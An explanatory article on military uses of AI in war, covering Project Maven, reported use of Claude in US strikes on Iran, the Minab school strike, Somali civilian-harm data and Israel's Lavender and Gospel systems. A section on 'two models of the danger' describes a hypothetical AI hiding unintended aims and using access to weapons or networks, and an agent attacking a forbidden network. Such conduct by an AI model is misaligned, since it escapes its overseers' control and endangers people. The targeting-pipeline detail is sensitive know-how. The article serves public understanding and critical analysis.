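# Military, criminal and activist uses of AI in armed conflict and their strategic effects

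## What counts as AI use in armed conflict

Artificial intelligence (AI) in armed conflict is the use of software for work in and around a war that once needed a person's eyes or judgement, such as sorting surveillance images, picking out targets, steering a drone, breaking into a computer network or writing propaganda. Armies, spies, armed groups, criminals and political activists use it, often through the same commercial products that office workers use.

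The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military has used AI more in that war than in any before it, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software, helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Some commentators call this the first AI war, a label that covers tools with little in common. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) objects to this kind of grouping in its title and examines intelligence processing, target recommendation and autonomous weapons one at a time. Following a single strike is the easiest way to see why they need separate treatment.

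### One strike, from aim to aftermath

The targeting cycle, or kill chain, is the military term for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and checking the result. Each army divides it slightly differently. A study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the effect. The example strike below is invented.

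In the goal-setting phase, a commander decides what to achieve, such as stopping rocket attacks on a port. AI has played little part in this phase so far. Blanchard and Bruun think its use here is probably more an aspiration than a reality, though AI-assisted wargames may indirectly influence a commander's aims.

The next step is identification. Satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted calls arrive from the area faster than any team of analysts could review them. Image-recognition software marks forty vehicles with the outline of a rocket launcher. A second program compares the marks with the calls and with earlier launch sites, and ranks a truck beside a warehouse first. It may also propose a weapon. Palantir's system recommends munitions based on stocks and past performance against similar targets, and assesses the legal grounds for an attack, according to Antena 3's *Războiul din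 Iran anunță o eră a bombardamentelor bazate pe AI*, a Romanian broadcaster's account of a report in the Guardian. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool with optional AI that scans data for signs that civilians or civilian buildings are at risk. Suppose it finds none, because a clinic moved into the back of the warehouse a month ago and no database has recorded the move. An officer and a lawyer then review a file that doesn't mention the clinic, and approve the strike.

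A pilot watching through a drone's camera picks out the truck. Close to the warehouse, jamming cuts the radio link, which would probably make an ordinary drone miss. This drone has terminal guidance, software that steers the last stretch of flight without a link, so it keeps the truck in view and hits it.

Finally, another program compares images from before and after the strike and marks a launcher as destroyed. If the truck was carrying pipes, the mistake is added to the data as a success, and the next truck like it will rank higher as a target. Blanchard and Bruun stress that real targeting moves back and forth between phases and sometimes involves several at once, so an error like this can soon do more damage. The fatal mistake about the clinic happened at a desk, before any weapon had moved.

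### Tools that advise and weapons that attack

A decision-support system did nearly all the work in the identification phase. Such software sorts data and recommends targets or actions, while a person formally decides. A report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes systems that inform decisions ranging from whom to attack to whom to detain and for how long. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists six functions. The software takes in data of all kinds, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares one picture among many people, and connects directly to existing systems. Once an officer has decided, the software can write the order and send it to the unit that will fire, so it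 helps carry out decisions as well as make them.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. The drone described above does not meet the definition, because a pilot chose the truck as its target before the link failed. It would qualify if its makers had built it to roam over a district and attack the first rocket launcher it recognised.

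Blanchard and Bruun describe the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems by how a mistake leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must first believe it and then act on it. The legal position also differs. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. That duty plainly covers autonomous weapons, but it is much less clear whether it covers software that makes recommendations.

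The same system can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages on its own. A decision-support system also becomes something close to an autonomous weapon when an officer approves every recommendation, even if it is still labelled decision support.

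The terms "large language model" and "AI agent" describe how software works rather than what job it does. A large language model is trained on text and can answer questions, write code and summarise documents. It can be part of a decision-support system. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that Maven uses Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. An analyst might use one to search an archive of intercepts, and a hacker might use one to break into a power company. In the hacker's case, no officer or lawyer reviews the software's output before it takes effect.

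### Automation bias and decision compression

A person who makes the final decision may still accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study that compares the US Military Academy with the general public, separates two forms. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission when they act on wrong guidance. In the invented strike, nobody looked for a clinic because the tool had flagged none (omission), and the officer approved the attack on a load of pipes because it was first on the list (commission). The study also covers the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine's advice even when it is good. Human review therefore does not guarantee a good decision. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public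 attitudes in nine countries, warns that time pressure and complexity can make oversight "more formal than meaningful". Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

Decision compression is the shortening of the time in which people plan, check and approve an action. Armies wanted this long before AI. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by academics for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, says that turning an aerial photograph into a finished target file could take weeks or months in the Second World War. Iraq's mobile missile launchers in 1991 and the armed drones of the early 2000s each gave the US military a reason to cut that time further. AI speeds up the reading and sorting of information, which had become the slow part. Mikolic-Torreira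 and Probasco say that 20 people at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Whether this is dangerous depends on how commanders use the hours they save. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Manson that AI handles the first screening so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. Commanders could instead use the time for more strikes, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that more attacks in quick succession leave less chance to discover that civilians are present. Antena 3 reports that David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London, also worries about "cognitive off-loading", in which people may feel detached from a strike when a machine has done the thinking behind it.

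Strike counts cannot show how much human review each target received, although people often use them that way. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer than that to consider each one, because many teams work side by side and planners can prepare files on fixed sites months ahead. Vision of Humanity, a peace-research website, cites a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and treats a remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as apparent confirmation that US forces have reached it. In the quoted remark, Cooper says only that AI can turn processes of hours or days into seconds, and he gives no rate of decisions. The useful figures would be how long reviewers spent on each recommendation and how often they refused one.

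### How such uses become known

No government has to tell the public how it used AI in a strike. The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) states this most bluntly, and although it is a newspaper column and not a legal authority, the wider record is consistent with it. CNA's *US military's reported use of Claude raises questions about AI in warfare* notes that no single binding treaty governs AI in war, and that the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, with at least 60 signatories, carries no legal consequences for a state that ignores it. Legislators can ask about AI use, but in November Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for American legislators to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting. The evidence is therefore fragmentary and comes mostly from people with something to gain or lose.

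Official statements are good evidence that a military uses AI but poor evidence of how it does so. Hawkins confirmed that Central Command uses "a variety of AI tools" against Iran, but declined to name them or their makers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose his words carefully when he told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". He was describing who gives the final approval, which leaves open how much that person relied on the software.

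Manson's report that forces were using Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign relies on anonymous sources familiar with the operations, and Manson does not specify whether they were officials. A careful reporter knows who the sources are and whether they were in a position to know, but readers have to take that on trust. Several newspapers with the same story may also have talked to the same few people. The sources' motives matter too, because they said Claude was working well while the Pentagon and Anthropic were openly disputing the terms of its use.

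Leaked accounts from serving soldiers, former employees or internal documents show daily practice most closely, including what officials would rather keep quiet. They tend to cover one unit over one period, and the leaker often has a grievance. Accounts deserve more weight when independent sources agree or documents support them. Blanchard and Bruun still write "reportedly" when they describe Israel's targeting software.

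AI companies publish reports on users they have banned for spying, fraud or hacking. These reports are strong evidence of what users attempted, because the companies can read both the users' prompts and the model's answers. They are weaker evidence of who the users were and whether their plans worked. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and each published case makes them look vigilant. They cannot see how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately.

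Security vendors, the firms that investigate break-ins, start from the malicious code and the victim's records. Code that contacts a language model while it runs is solid proof of AI use. Tidy comments in the code or an unusually fluent fraudulent email are only hints. Vendors also have a financial interest in what they report, because they sell protection against the threats they describe.

Analysts use satellite images, video and munition fragments to work out what a strike hit, when, and with which weapon, but they can rarely tell whether software proposed the target. AI could explain a high tempo of strikes, but so could a large staff working from a long list of targets.

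The strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war shows how little the available evidence can establish about AI use. The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026) reported an unverified toll from Iranian authorities of at least 168 people, many of them schoolgirls. Lyngaas later gave the same number, citing Iranian state media, but described the dead as children. The school stood next to a military building. In March President Trump said he had seen nothing to confirm American responsibility, while several news reports said that investigators believed the missile was American. By May Lyngaas was calling it a US strike without qualification. There was far less evidence about whether AI was involved. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that a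 Ukrainian drone developer saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but this was an informed outsider's guess. The 120 House Democrats who wrote to Hegseth in March asked what role AI had played, if any, and Democratic lawmakers wrote again in September about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026).

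A use of AI is confirmed when a named party with direct knowledge acknowledges it, or when authenticated documents or technical traces show it. It is reported when journalists attribute the claim to anonymous sources. It is inferred when someone concludes from results, such as the pace of strikes, that AI was used. By these definitions, the American use of AI against Iran is confirmed, the use of Claude for that purpose is reported, and any role for AI in the Minab strike is at most inferred.

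### Two models of the danger

People who worry about where the use of AI in armed conflict will lead tend to have one of two models in mind. In the single-system model, the main risk is that one capable AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It might acquire those aims by accident in training, hide them or act too fast for anyone to notice, and use whatever access it has to weapons, networks or people. Armed conflict matters in this model mainly because it gives such systems more access and leaves their overseers with less time to respond. The remedy is technical and consists of building systems that have the intended aims and keeping the ability to shut them down.

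In the ecosystem model, the main risk comes from many actors and their AI systems adapting to one another under competition. Each army, company, gang or activist group adopts what seems to work because it expects its rivals to do the same. Checks gradually weaken because they take time, and methods spread from strong actors to weak ones. The overall result may be one that no participant would have chosen, even if every AI system follows its instructions. Remedies have to change how actors relate to one another, through treaties, export controls, shared defences or liability.

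The two pictures lead to different expectations about actual cases.

| | Single-system model | Ecosystem model |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | One AI system, or copies of it | Many people and organisations, with their AI tools |
| Did people order it? | No, and they may have forbidden it | Usually yes, or they knowingly ran the risk |
| Do rivals copy it? | Not on purpose, since nobody wants the failure | Yes, and quickly if it works |
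| Does fixing one system remove the danger? | Largely, if the fix comes in time and reaches every copy | No, since other actors and tools fill the gap |

Some cases will fit neither column well. In the hypothetical strike, people ordered the attack, nobody wanted the clinic hit, and no software had aims of its own. That looks like an ordinary accident with a new tool. It would support the ecosystem model only if competition explained why the officer had so little time to look. Support for the single-system model would require a different kind of case, such as an agent attacking a network that its operators had told it to leave alone.

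## Project Maven and American targeting, from Somalia to Iran

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme that brought AI into American targeting. It started in 2017 with the task of picking out people and vehicles in drone video, and grew into the Maven Smart System, which American staff used to plan strikes on Iran in 2026. Much of what the public knows about its early years comes from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) combines the book's account with records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes.

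### From drone video to a planning platform

Contractors trained the first image-recognition models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. In December 2017 the military began using the models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, where special forces at Baledogle airbase received them. The first generation worked poorly, detecting objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, according to Manson's book as cited in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Airwars analysis on the website Bot Mutiny. A detection model learns what a truck looks like from examples, so it tends to do worse where the light, soil or camera angle differs from those examples. The figures are not specific to Somalia, where the models may have done better because the training footage came from there.

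Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Manson adds that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. She presumably means the risks to the military, since a false detection was just as dangerous to the people under the drone.

Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner on Maven, and Palantir replaced it after Google withdrew in 2018. Palantir supplied the Maven Smart System, which gathers different data feeds on a single screen and helps staff act on them. The name Maven now covers both the detection models that several contractors built and the platform on which people see the results and plan attacks. By May 2025 more than 20,000 military personnel were using the platform, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. In 2026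 the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders that the platform would become a programme of record, which secures its place across the armed forces.

### How a target passes through the system

Maven takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and text. Detection models scan the images and video and mark anything that resembles what they were trained to find. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the process at a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, published by the Arms Control Association, applies his description to the Iran campaign.

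The platform then puts the results on one map, which the military calls a common operating picture. It fuses the feeds largely by matching places and times. If a radar return, a radio signal and a shape in a drone's video all come from the same bend in a road within the same minute, an analyst sees one object with three kinds of evidence behind it, rather than the three unrelated alerts that would once have appeared on three screens. Watching the object for days reveals its pattern of life, such as where a truck parks at night. The map can also include older intelligence records, so a building labeled as a barracks may no longer be one if the record is out of date.

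Maven then produces a list of proposed targets. During the Iran campaign it suggested hundreds, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by The Decoder. Nobody has published the rules it uses to rank them. Maven also identifies the friendly unit best positioned to hit each target and drafts courses of action, which cover the direction of attack and the munition.

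A person then approves or refuses the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His statement does not cover how senior that person is or how much of the file they read. Because a person decides, Maven would fall outside the autonomous weapons treaty that states were discussing at a United Nations conference in November 2026.

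Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found the clearest measured benefit in their Georgetown study of the XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people did the targeting work of 2,000. The comparison measures labour and not accuracy, and it sets the 2003 invasion of Iraq against 2022, when the corps was not fighting an invasion. Some of the saving must also come from ordinary progress in computers and networks over those nineteen years. Even a far smaller saving would matter, because fewer people would have a chance to notice errors in each target file.

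### A vehicle near Barisha

On an October night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was riding home from work at an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

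The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's role was secret until Manson's book reported it, and it remains unconfirmed. Shabibi's account also combines Manson's report of a detection with Barakat's account of an attack. The time and place make it likely that both involve the same vehicle.

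If they do, AI made a difference that night, and its effect is unusually easy to trace. Human observers had missed the vehicle, and without the software it would probably have driven on. The software correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of the model's accuracy would count Barisha as a success. But the detection could not show who was inside or where they were going, and the commander had to judge that in the middle of a raid.

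### Civilian deaths in Somalia

One case cannot show whether Maven made American strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi looked for an answer in Somalia by comparing the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after. Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in the country going back to 2007. The first three rows below are Bot Mutiny's figures, and the last is calculated from them by division.

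| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Airwars counts strikes whether or not the military has acknowledged them, and it grades each claim of civilian harm. A "fair" rating requires at least two credible sources. When Airwars launched its Somalia data, 31 of 61 alleged incidents since 2007 had either received that rating or been confirmed by US Africa Command (The Intercept, 2020). The minimum counts are therefore conservative, but they depend on how many reporters and witnesses could reach strike sites, which may have changed between the two periods.

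Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The evidence that individual strikes became more likely to harm civilians is thin. The published proportions imply that about 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and about 31 of 153 in the second. If strikes were independent and the underlying risk had not changed, a gap that wide would still occur about one time in four.

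Maven could still have caused more deaths by supplying more targets. Shabibi points out that a rise in strikes is consistent with the programme's goals of finding more targets and striking them faster. But other changes at almost the same time also favoured more strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Some of the looser rules were already in force during the last months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even less clear.

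The longer record suggests that policy mattered a great deal. According to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia*, the US carried out 48 strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under Joe Biden. The number fell by three quarters under Biden while Maven was gaining users across the military. Maven alone therefore cannot explain the number of strikes, although a president who wants more strikes can get more of them with a better tool for finding targets.

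A convincing test would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon keeps that information classified, and Shabibi concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is close to impossible without it. The Intercept nevertheless published the analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which is accurate about the order of events but easy to misread as a claim about cause. Shabibi concludes more carefully that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data could hardly have shown such an improvement, because the totals might look the same if Maven had made each strike safer while looser rules made each strike more dangerous.

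### Claude, Venezuela and the first day in Iran

By the time the war with Iran began, the US military was using a large language model alongside Maven's image recognition. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a scholar and former naval intelligence officer, Maven's algorithms identify potential targets from satellite and other data. Anthropic's Claude, which the essay classes as decision support, helps planners sort the information and set priorities.

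Claude's reported contribution grew as the story spread. In the first days of the war, The Decoder reported that the combined system had suggested hundreds of targets and that the military had struck about 1,000 in the first 24 hours. A later Decoder article said that Claude itself had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that more than 3,000 targets had been attacked with intelligence that Claude had gathered. These claims describe different things, and the first is the safest to rely on. Many of the targets American forces struck on the first day had probably been in military databases for years before anyone connected a language model to those databases.

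The military also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the Georgia Tech essay cites. Far less is public about what Claude did there. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the military's AI is designed mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, such as Maduro. That makes a role for AI plausible, but it does not establish what Claude contributed.

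Officials have broadly confirmed this account. Cooper said that AI systems helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, and Stanley explained what Maven does. Neither appears to have named Claude. They had a reason not to, because the administration had announced a ban on Anthropic's products hours before the bombing began, allowing six months to phase them out.

### The school at Minab

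The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated new, separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. According to Semafor, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

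At least one American analyst also noticed the change, and in 2019 recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database continued to list the site as a military facility, and the warning stayed for seven years where the people choosing targets would not see it.

Most of the detail about what happened next comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg report, based on anonymous officials who knew the findings of the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described a series of preventable lapses. Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of that work in minutes, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school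 strike* relays. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map civilian surroundings and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February. Airwars (2026), in a record last updated on 8 October, reports at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Officials cited by Bloomberg put the number of children killed at 123. Iranian authorities have put the total death toll at 168 or more.

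Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the girls' school, but Trump blamed Iran. Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school*, compared his claim with open-source evidence of a Tomahawk, a missile that no other country in the war possesses. By June the military had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. In July the Associated Press reported, in a reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

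In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in the city of Lamerd. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding back the Pentagon's nearly finished report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

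### Whether AI had a part in the error

People, not AI, classified the site as military and failed to correct the record. Semafor's sources therefore blamed human-maintained data. They stressed that the military's AI is mostly meant for finding new or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site the military had identified long before. The New York Times reported that the error did not surprise current and former officials.

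Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which may explain why nobody caught the error. This is automation bias, specifically an error of omission. Before Bloomberg's report, any role for AI in the strike was only an inference. Now anonymous officials have described one, citing an unpublished document.

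In an earlier account, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the failure was close to the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode the software's warning. Both accounts could be true, since the alerts may have come from a program other than Maven, or may have marked the file as old without showing that anything on the ground had changed. The remedy depends on which failure occurred, because better software would help staff who wrongly expect a warning but would do little about commanders who dismiss warnings.

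Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. That may be a fair account of its duties, but after the strike the company added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for signs that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies. Software can therefore apparently do at least some of the checking that staff wrongly assumed it was doing in February.

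EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Fuller summaries of Bloomberg's reporting in the Indian press do not mention this, and The New Indian Express cautions that no reporting so far has shown that software chose the school on its own. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. Even if Maven did list the site, it would have been using a label that people had given the building years earlier.

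The best-supported reading is that AI helped an old human mistake go uncorrected. It let a smaller staff prepare more targets in less time, and it led some of them to trust the data more than they should have. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the software had aims of its own, so Minab offers little support for the single-system model. It also fits the ecosystem model only loosely, because the pressure for speed came from a presidential order for a massive first strike, and no one has shown that competition with a rival's AI prompted that order.

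### The argument over speed and precision

The Pentagon justifies Maven by pointing to the volume of sensor data and to targets that move away before a slow process finishes. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Washington Post that AI lets the military prepare target files at machine speed. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

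This argument has some merit. Software that can identify a vehicle on a dark road could in principle identify a playground, and fatigue would not affect its review of hundreds of files a day. A search of all existing target files for signs of civilian use would have taken a human staff months, and it might have found the school.

Critics reply that the benefit depends on checks that people tend to skip. According to Futurism, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that commanders are supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently but may come to defer to them too readily. Scharre partly agrees, saying that people must check the output of generative AI when lives are at stake. The Georgia Tech essay argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them.

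Both sides accept that Maven saves time. In the opening assault on Iran, the one case with a detailed public account, commanders used the time saved to strike more targets sooner rather than for checking, though another commander could have used the same software differently. The Pentagon had already cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians.

Claims about precision also conflate hitting the chosen point with choosing the right one. The missiles at Minab seem to have hit the site that planners had selected, but satellite guidance and good engineering deliver that accuracy with or without AI. Maven's contribution has to be judged on the choice of targets, and the Pentagon has published no figures on how often the targets Maven proposes turn out to be wrong.

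Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm with the public in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The command counted at least 104 American strikes in Somalia between January and the end of November 2026.

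## Israel's AI-assisted target lists in Gaza

Israel's military used AI to help draw up lists of bombing targets in Gaza during the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. American staff used Maven mainly to find objects and sites, but Israeli intelligence officers have described software that also scored individual people and alerted staff when those people came home. They described three systems called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), Lavender and "Where's Daddy?".

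Most of the public detail comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, a left-leaning Israeli outlet, and its sister publication Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) covers the Gospel and relies on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six anonymous intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

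### From a score to a bombed house

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, which can include the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The military keeps the system's exact inputs secret, but one source told +972 Magazine that it handles more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could. A person looks at each recommendation before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it, according to a former intelligence officer. The target file also includes an estimate of how many civilians the attack will kill.

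Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-supported targeting division produced 100 a day during the May 2021 operation. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cautions that these figures measure how fast targets were proposed and do not show that strikes rose by as much.

Lavender scores people using surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, according to the officers. They said it learns the characteristics of known militants and looks for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of useful clues, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not name Lavender, so these examples only suggest what the system might use. They would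 be poor clues in wartime, when families flee their homes and lend each other phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who co-wrote a 2026 paper on Lavender with legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, says in the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026) that the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers label some people as known militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, including militants they have not yet found. Because the training data has no group of confirmed civilians, developers cannot simply count the system's mistakes in it, and someone has to check a sample of the flagged people by hand.

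The labels in the training data can also be wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A system that learns from such examples will tend to flag other people who communicate like civil defence workers.

Lavender gives each person a score from 1 to 100, and staff choose the threshold above which someone becomes a potential target. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Officers said the only human check on the identity of suspected junior militants was whether the person was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said this meant listening to the person's voice. A separate check then covered expected civilian deaths.

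The army uses software called "Where's Daddy?" to time its strikes. Staff enter names from the target lists, and the software tracks thousands of people at once, using surveillance data that links each person to a family house. When someone on the list arrives home, it alerts a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

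An error can pass through all of these steps. Suppose a militant gives his phone to his brother. The phone's history produces a high score, the brother passes the check on the target's sex because his voice is a man's, and the tracking leads to his house, where he is at home with his children. B. said that mix-ups of this kind caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

### Who supplied the figures

The numbers that people quote about Lavender come from different officers and measure different things.

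| Reported figure | Who supplied it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | Potential targets at the system's peak, not people attacked |
| About 10% error | Officers who knew of an internal check | Wrong flags in a random sample of several hundred |
| About 20 seconds | B. | His own check that a junior suspect was male |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers, who gave one figure each | Deaths the army permitted per junior suspect in the first weeks |
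| More than 100 civilians | Several officers | Deaths the army sometimes permitted to kill one senior commander |

The officers had direct experience of the work, and some defended the system, which makes a coordinated effort to discredit it less likely. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But the Guardian's early report is not separate confirmation, because it used the same six testimonies, which +972 had shared with it.

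The accounts also differ on timing. Sources said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, while another source said tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems a few weeks in. If E. is right, the mass bombing of junior suspects may have overlapped only very briefly with the army's use of the lists without further checks.

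### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. According to the statement, IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for every strike, and most of the munitions used are precision-guided. The statement does not mention "Where's Daddy?". On 7 April 2024, the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended Lavender (UPI, 2024). Israel has also likened it to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying “AI”*.

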